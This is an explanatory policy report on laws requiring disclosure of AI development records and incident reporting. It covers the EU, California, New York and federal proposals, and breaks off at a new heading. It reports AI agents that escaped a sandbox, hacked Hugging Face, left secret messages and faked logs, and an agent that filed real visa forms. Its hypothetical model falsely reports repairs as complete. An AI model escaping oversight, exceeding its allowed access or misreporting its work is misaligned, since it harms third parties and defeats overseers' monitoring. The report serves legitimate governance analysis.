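# Mandatory disclosure of AI development records and its effect on incident response

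## What are AI development records, and what would disclosing them mean?

AI development records document how a developer made an AI system, including which data went into it, what settings the training runs used, which experiments came before, how the system performed in tests, and why people chose one option over another. AI companies keep many such records for their own use and publish few of them. Some laws already require developers of the most capable models to publish or file information about their work, and newer proposals would expand that requirement. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

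The policy question is what developers should have to record, how long they should keep those records, and who may see them. This matters in large part because when an AI system causes harm, someone has to find out why, and the cause may be a decision the developer made months before release.

### The records of one model, from first experiment to release

Suppose a company develops a language model, Alder, over a year. Researchers compare data sources and settings on small, cheap models before they commit to an expensive run. Each trial leaves a configuration (the file of settings that the training program reads), a code version (an identifier for the exact state of the software) and a set of measurements. A research log is a dated list of the trials, including who or what ran each one and the result.

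Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. The developer's data manifest lists the datasets, their versions and their proportions. The configuration sets values such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights (its internal numbers), and the batch size, the amount of text used for each update. During the run, the software logs the loss, a measure of prediction error, and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point.

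The *Marin 8B Retrospective* gives real values for all of these. It covers a model with roughly eight billion weights from Marin, an open laboratory that documents its work in public. The first data mix was 92.6% filtered web text, 6.1% computer code and 1.3% mathematical text. The team kept a full checkpoint every 20,000 steps. It also saved temporary checkpoints far more often, deleting them as it saved new ones.

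In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For Alder, these stages add the example sets, the guidelines for whoever wrote them, the training environments (the simulated settings where the model attempts tasks), the reward (the scoring rule) and more checkpoints. Real pipelines can have more steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open model, lists six training stages and a released checkpoint for each.

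Evaluation tests a checkpoint for ability and for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. To interpret a score later, a reader needs the test version, the identity of the checkpoint tested, and some account of whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model can then answer from memory.

Alder's developer then lets its staff use the model. Companies that build the most capable systems often do this before public release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop on automated AI research. The records of internal use are access permissions, monitoring alerts and transcripts. A transcript records one run by an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. It contains the agent's inputs, actions and tool calls, as well as its written reasoning if the developer keeps it.

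Deployment, the release to customers, adds records of the release approval, safeguard settings, usage and later changes. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) divide what a developer should preserve at this stage into technical and organisational context. Technical context covers information such as user interactions, agents' actions and permission changes. Organisational context covers information such as design changes, documented safeguards and the route that approvals and warnings took.

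### Logs and reasons

Computers produce most of these records automatically. A training program cannot run without a configuration, and the usual software logs the loss by default. But a record of the reasons for a decision exists only if someone writes it.

Technical definitions of a model's records tend to cover what a machine can list. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking where models come from, includes the training dataset, algorithm, software framework, configuration and metadata such as the licence among a model's artifacts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Documentation* (2024) gives a similar list from one commenter, who proposed that developers keep at least what they would need to retrain the model, including the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. An investigator with those records could in principle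 rebuild Alder without learning why its developer chose the reward that it did.

Marin, the open laboratory, keeps the two kinds of record side by side. For every experiment, it opens an issue, which is a public discussion page on the software site GitHub. Several of its run reports on Weights & Biases, a service that logs training automatically, have descriptions that only point to such an issue "for narrative". Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with the issue, the automatic report and, for some of them, a one-line conclusion that people have checked by hand.

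One fault in the eight-billion-weight model shows what each kind of record is good for. Partway through the run, the team took a copy of the model and lowered its learning rate further than before, and the training loss began to creep upwards. The charts showed the rise but not its cause. The team tried two changes to the training setup without success, and a second attempt with a gentler schedule had the same trouble. They finally ran it again with extra measurements and found that the weights in the model's output layer were growing out of control. Adding z-loss, a small penalty on the model's raw output scores, fixed the problem. Marin explains in the retrospective that the team had left z-loss out at the start because training looked stable and they wanted to keep things simple. An outsider could have seen from the configuration that the penalty was missing, but would have needed the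 written account to learn why.

Written accounts can be inaccurate, especially when people write them afterwards. The same retrospective says it may contain minor inaccuracies, and it seems to contain at least one. Its overview says the batch size rose by 50% at the second phase, but the detailed passage says it tripled, from about 4 million to about 12 million tokens. The learning rate changed by a factor of the square root of three at the same time, which fits the larger increase, and the published specification for that phase should show which figure is correct. An investigator would want both the log and the narrative, if only to check one against the other.

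### When AI agents do the research

AI models increasingly do research work that people used to do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, quotes OpenAI's statement that its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to improve the training of later versions. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a frontier company used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. They also describe models that filter training data and grade answers at massive scale, work that once needed human judgement.

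Building each of those environments involves training decisions, which are choices that shape how the model will behave, such as what the task is, what counts as success, and what earns no credit. A colleague can ask a person who built an environment about those choices a year later, but if an agent built it, the agent's transcript may be the only record of the choices and any reasons for them. A developer that deletes such transcripts after a few weeks to save storage is therefore deleting part of its research log.

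Automating AI development could make the written record richer, since agents that work through text leave far more of it than human researchers do. But Toner and colleagues expect heavier automation to yield fewer outputs that people can read and less time for review. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the memory systems agents rely on today may not support tracing and investigation well.

### Creating, preserving and disclosing

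Debates about "transparency" often conflate three legal duties. A creation duty requires the developer to record information it might not otherwise have written down. A preservation duty requires it to keep specified records for a set time, whether or not anyone asks for them. A disclosure duty requires it to give records, or summaries of them, to someone else.

NTIA treats keeping records as a separate question from creating them. It agrees in general that developers should keep documentation while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterward. Among the commenters it cites, a law firm suggested three years and a music trade association suggested at least seven.

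Developers often have records that they do not disclose. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the public documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 criteria, and none met all 24. Among the 27 releases whose developers publish the weights but little else, none disclosed, to the audit's standard, how its training data was divided among subject domains. Their developers must have had records of what went into training, since the training program has to read its data from somewhere. Islam and Zaman note that a failed criterion shows only that disclosure was insufficient, not what the developer did or kept.

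A few developers disclose almost everything to the public. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its release as the complete "model flow", with every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with code, dataset versions and intermediate checkpoints so that outsiders can retrace each stage. But Islam and Zaman gave Olmo 3 only 17 of 24 points, and disclosure of model dependencies was one of the criteria it missed. Developers and auditors can disagree about what complete disclosure means, so a law that only demanded "full records" would soon lead to court disputes over the term.

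Developers can disclose records to the public, a regulator or an investigator. A regulator receives filings on a schedule or after an event, and may keep them confidential. An investigator asks for particular records once something has gone wrong. A single statute can require disclosure to more than one of these recipients. Under New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and also submit summaries of risk assessments to the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

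One example is the record of a change made while training Alder. In March, during reinforcement learning, the model keeps giving up on hard programming tasks, so an engineer changes the reward to give credit for partly working programs. A colleague objects that the model may learn to pass off unfinished work as finished, but the engineer goes ahead. Eighteen months later, Alder reports a repair as complete when it is not, and the customer's system fails. An investigator wants to know whether the March change contributed to the failure.

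| Duties in force | What the investigator can get |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever the developer happened to keep and agrees to hand over |
| Preserve only | The old and new reward settings survive; the reason and the objection may never have existed in writing |
| Create only | Someone wrote down the reason and the objection, but the developer may since have deleted both |
| Create and preserve | The full entry exists, and the investigator still needs consent or a court order to see it |
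| Create, preserve and disclose to investigators on request | The full entry, with the settings and any other records the duty covers |
| Disclose a summary to the public, and nothing else | Perhaps a sentence saying that training included programming tasks |

The public summary, which is what most people think of as disclosure, helps this investigator least. It may have other uses, such as letting customers and researchers compare developers.

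### Incidents, near misses, reporting and response

Definitions of an AI incident vary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues, who compare these definitions, list the boundary between events that caused harm and events that nearly did as an open problem. It is clearer to reserve "incident" for events that caused harm and to use "near miss" for events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A serious incident is one that involves grave harm, and each law sets its own threshold for that.

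The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formally notifying a public authority that a qualifying incident has happened, and incident response as containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels so that minor reports don't obscure the important ones. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued for mandatory reports of near misses as well. The Forum's members would bear the burden of such a rule, which is a reason to read its preference with some care, though its concern about volume is fair.

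Root cause analysis is the search for why an incident happened, and it often has to continue after the response team has shut the system down and the first report has gone in. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines which assume a finished root cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. Development records ought to matter most for this analysis. A team can usually cut off a misbehaving agent without knowing how the developer trained it, but it will struggle to explain the behaviour, or to judge whether related models share the flaw, unless it can examine how the model was trained.

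The claim to test is that required records would shorten investigations and make AI safer. Either effect could occur without the other. An inquiry might finish in half the time and change nothing about the next model. A duty to write down reasons might also improve decisions even if no investigator read them, as NTIA suggests when it says that documentation makes developers more reflective about the effects of their systems. Records also don't help without people able to use them. The Forum similarly says that a mandate to submit reports does not create the capacity to act on them.

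Developers already keep configurations, code versions and many checkpoints, because they cannot train a model without them. Any estimate of a mandate's benefit should therefore count only what the mandate adds: reasons that nobody would otherwise have written down, records that developers would otherwise have deleted, and access that they would otherwise have refused or delayed.

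## What do current laws require developers to record and report?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires developers to keep a research log. EU law comes closest, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices and the reasons for them, and to give that document to regulators on request. US state laws require published safety policies, summaries of risk assessments and short reports of the worst incidents, but there is no general federal requirement to record or report.

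### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and another for "high-risk" systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and border control.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers, the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture, the computing power used in training, where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned it. It must also describe the training methods, what the model is meant to optimise for, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Of the provisions discussed in this section, this one comes closest to requiring developers to record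 the reasons for their training decisions.

How much an investigator would learn from this depends on what counts as "key". Alder's documentation, for example, might state that reinforcement learning rewarded solutions to programming tasks, including partial ones. It would probably not mention that the reward changed in March or which colleague opposed the change, and the developer could argue that Annex XI required neither detail. The documentation describes the finished model, so it can omit abandoned experiments. Annex XI also does not require developers to keep checkpoints or the transcripts of agents that did research work.

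The AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) and national authorities can request this documentation, but the provider does not publish it. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

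The Act does not say how long a provider must keep old versions of the document. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep them until ten years after the model's release. Investigators will want these versions because they show what the developer wrote before anything went wrong.

The Code is voluntary. It sets out steps a developer can take to comply with the Act, and signatories of its safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to a guide by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

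Commitment 9 of that chapter covers serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies must keep the related documentation for at least five years. The deadline for the first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

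The Code also requires a root cause analysis, though not in the first report, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about early deadlines. But this analysis mostly deals with the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A company could cover all of those without examining the training decisions that made the model prone to the behaviour. The five-year rule applies only to what the company gathers in tracking and reporting incidents, so it would not stop a developer from deleting the logs of an early experiment that nobody has yet connected to an incident.

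Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs cover what a system did in use, while its development history belongs in separate technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years.

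Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which prevents an early patch from destroying evidence.

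These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

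The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

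Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers file them confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, which also takes incident reports from developers and the public.

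Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law does not define "discover", as a compliance guide on Mondaq points out, so each company has to decide for itself when it has discovered an incident. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis described the limit as 15 days from the incident, which would have given companies less time to report.

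Cal OES's form has four items: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report would break the law but not face this fine.

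SB 53 requires developers to preserve almost no records. Its only retention period is five years, for information that a developer redacts from a document it publishes. A developer could delete training logs, agent transcripts or the full assessment behind a quarterly summary without breaching that rule, although the ordinary law against destroying evidence applies once it expects a lawsuit. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but this is the only kind of change that the law requires it to explain. It does not have to explain a change to the training reward.

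*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The statute's provisions for these checks look weak. Cal OES must review incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to demand the records behind them. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but this helps only once there are grounds for suspicion.

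California's other law on development records, AB 2013, covers training data. It applies to developers of any size whose generative AI systems are available to Californians. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, they must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources and owners, the approximate number of data points, any cleaning and processing, the dates of collection and first use, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models or programs. The law counts fine-tuning as training and requires an update after a substantial modification. It has no penalty clause of its own.

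An investigator could learn from an AB 2013 summary that a developer licensed a set of programming exercises, and in which month the developer first used it. The summary does not have to include the proportions of the data mix, why the developer chose that mix, or what reward the model received for solving the exercises.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that the final amendment brought the act closer to California's SB 53 but kept a much shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours. Before that amendment, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that companies must also report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred, whereas California's duty applies to incidents they have actually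 discovered. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, reports must contain the same four items as in California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), also published before the final amendment, put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law may end up more demanding than California's, because the RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. That office might be able to require fuller reports without new legislation. In California, the rulemaking power in SB 53's incident section is for accepting equivalent federal standards in place of the state's own.

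Illinois's SB 315 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines exactly as California and New York do. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the limits some state laws place on sharing what companies submit about their internal use of models. They mention Illinois as a state where one agency could hold useful information that the federal officials who need it never see.

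No single federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, a news broadcaster. Other laws apply in particular cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. These rules depend on who suffered a loss or whom the company misled, and none was written to preserve a record of how a model was trained.

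The table sets out the main terms. Dashes mark terms that the commentary on New York and Illinois cited above does not give.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must record or report | Kept for | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, with an open-source exception | Technical documentation, including key design choices and reasons; summary of training content | No period in the Act for providers; ten years under the Code | AI Office and national authorities on request; the public gets the summary | Ready at release, then kept current | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
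| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Serious incidents, with root cause analysis | At least five years | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | None of its own; the Act's fines can apply | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers; users of the systems for some logs | Automatic event logs; technical documentation; serious incidents | Logs six months or more; documentation ten years | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days for incidents | National penalties, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for most provider duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |
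| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; stricter rules above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; risk summaries; critical safety incidents | Five years, for redacted information only | The public; Cal OES | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; internal-use summaries every three months by default | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of public generative AI systems | High-level summary of training data | No period | The public | Before release or substantial modification | None of its own | January 2026 |
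| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework; risk summaries; critical safety incidents | – | The public; Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, as reported in December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; internal-use assessments | – | A state agency | – | – | – |

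Only the EU's documentation rules directly address training decisions, and they leave the provider some freedom to decide which decisions count. AB 2013 covers one kind of training decision, the choice of data, but requires only a summary. The incident and risk provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require only summaries. A developer might mention a training decision in a risk assessment, and the summary might include some of that, but neither law requires this.

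### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable in California?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, when SB 53 had been in force for over six months.

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the reported statements, neither Snow nor the spokesperson explained which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

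Most of SB 53's definition is easy to rule out for the breach. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, subject to the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Nobody has reported physical injury from the breach, or damage on that scale.

The remaining clause covers deception and does not require an injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena, both lawyers, analysed the clause in July and found every element open to argument.

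The evaluation exception in California's AI law covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the model's deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it more broadly, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, and the statutory text better supports their reading. Under the broader reading, a company could avoid the law for almost anything a model did by having the model do it during a test.

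In July, it was harder to judge whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They got around restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena noted that a model might have been using every available means to finish its task. Public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had given the state's view, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them is very close to what the clause describes.

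The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The conduct resembled two items on the law's list, an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the monetary harm was limited and that the incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They add that nearly every gain in ability increases potential harm to some degree. A lawyer for the state could answer that the clause requires evidence of a higher risk, not proof of a disaster, and that agents able to break into one company unprompted might do the same to a more dangerous target. Both Snow's conclusion and the opposite one are defensible, because the statute doesn't say how large an increase must be to count as material, or what to measure it against.

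Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. But a developer that sees odd behaviour has not necessarily "discovered" a critical safety incident, because it may need weeks to learn whether the behaviour was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so a law should not make reporting depend on already having it. SB 53 lets developers amend a report, but it does not say what happens when later evidence makes an event reportable after a company had judged that it wasn't.

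New York's law would partly help if its final text includes the reasonable-belief trigger that Route Fifty describes. A developer that saw signs of faked logs could not then delay reporting until it was certain of the facts. But the law uses the same definition as California's, so the argument over catastrophic risk would remain.

Even if the law had clearly required a report, California would have learned very little from it. The four items on the form would not have covered how secure the sandbox was, what prompts and incentives the agents had, or whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, all of which Arnold and Llerena list as open questions. They also would not have covered the training that produced the agents. OpenAI itself asked California in August to broaden the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

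Under SB 53, the state can also act when an incident doesn't meet the reporting threshold, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. That framework must cover risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. Investigators could obtain development records that no incident report would contain, if OpenAI still has them.

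### The notice to the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. If the notice was a serious-incident report under Commitment 9, the Code then calls for OpenAI to send updates every four weeks, submit a final report with a root cause analysis, and keep the incident file for five years.

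The notice did not oblige anyone outside OpenAI to investigate. GovAI explains that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had enforcement powers to demand the technical documentation and have independent experts evaluate a model, but receiving a report does not oblige it to use them.

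The Act may not have covered all of the breach, either. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI meant to test it inside a sandbox. OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied, while the AI Office could reply that the test stopped being a laboratory exercise once the agents reached another company's servers. The duty to have documentation ready also begins only when a model is put on the market, so the AI Office could request the file for a released model but might find that no file yet existed for the unreleased model it most wanted to understand.

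## What further records would the new proposals require?

None of the main US proposals from 2026 would clearly require a developer to keep a research log. Most would require incident notices and summaries of risk assessments, much as California already does and New York will from January 2027. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers research in the most detail. It would require companies to keep internal records and report quarterly figures on how much of their AI research they have automated. The research organisation GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve, which could include research logs.

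### Notices after an incident

Companies in the United States mostly decide for themselves when to tell anyone that an AI agent has broken out of a test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

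Two bills in the House of Representatives would set federal deadlines. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), a developer would have seven days after discovering an incident to notify the Department of Commerce. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Reportable incidents include a model trying to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control. They also include unauthorised access to a model's weights and incidents involving possible chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

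Moran's bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, and one of its triggers can apply even when nothing has gone wrong. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause that applies when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The clause would alert the Commerce Department to the model's existence, but an alert provides much less information than a record of the experiments that produced the model.

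Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the broader FRONTIER Act in July. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Its definition of such an incident is wider than California's and includes losing control of a model, even without injury or damage. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, unless it could argue that a sandbox escape is not a loss of control. The report would be brief, covering the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Commerce Department could ask for more through later regulations, but the bill as introduced gives the department no power to demand documents.

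Two other duties in the FRONTIER Act cover a slightly earlier stage, when a developer uses a model internally. The developer's published safety framework would have to explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding on such use. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic, confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's SB 53 already has very similar requirements, and the FRONTIER Act would override it and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

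If Alder, the model in the earlier example, caused a reportable incident, the Commerce Department would learn when it happened and what kind of incident it was. The department would find out that an engineer had changed the reward in March, or that a colleague had objected, only if the developer volunteered this.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, and Politico reported in October that the company had been pitching it privately to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says a company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents proposals Anthropic had already published. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that covered developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would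 review each developer regularly and tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. None of these duties calls for a record of research steps.

The draft could also remove duties that exist today. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that it would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. According to Wiblin, the company has so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Without further changes, the federal incident rules would still replace the state ones.

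### Preserving evidence before anyone asks for it

An incident notice is of little use to an investigator if the developer has already deleted the records that would explain the incident. In a September 2026 brief, GovAI asks lawmakers to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. It also proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation, after which the developer would have to plan how to fix the failure and someone would check that the failure had been fixed.

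The brief argues that existing rules are not revealing these events. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, yet the public learned of the recent cases from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

A law that only told developers to keep "relevant" records would leave them to guess, months or years ahead, which records an investigator would need. For example, the transcript of the agent that built one of Alder's training environments seems unimportant until Alder causes harm. A specific list could include such transcripts and set how long developers must keep them. But it could also omit them, so the effect of GovAI's recommendation depends heavily on what lawmakers include.

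Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. Including these records can help explain why an agent acted as it did. But they cover only what the agent did in a particular run, so an investigator would need other records to learn how the developer trained it.

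In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that, under these practices, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes, write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before the systems resume work.

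Most of these steps begin after something has gone wrong. Tamper-resistant logs are the exception, because a developer has to set them up beforehand. A company that followed the guidance closely would therefore have a good record of its agents' actions, including those of research agents if the logging covered them, but it might have no record of why its staff chose a particular reward.

The guidance defines a "control incident" broadly, as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. An incident can qualify even if it affects no outsider. Actions that an attacker directs, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, don't count. One event that seems to fit involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load,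 the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department across May and August. The department processed none of them.

The practices also define a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and provide channels for reporting both to the three agencies. The White House has taken a firmer tone. According to Hoefer, its Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused, since Fischer and Presta found in late November that no federal law clearly requires such reports.

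Arnold and Llerena, the lawyers who analysed California's reporting threshold, want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to produce documents and testimony. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aircraft accidents. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for its investigators. An AI investigation would open only on clear triggers and be limited to the incident. The new body could demand the settings and discussion behind Alder's March change, which no incident notice would contain. But it could not recover records the developer had deleted, so its value would depend on developers being required to preserve records from well before the incident.

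### Public information about training

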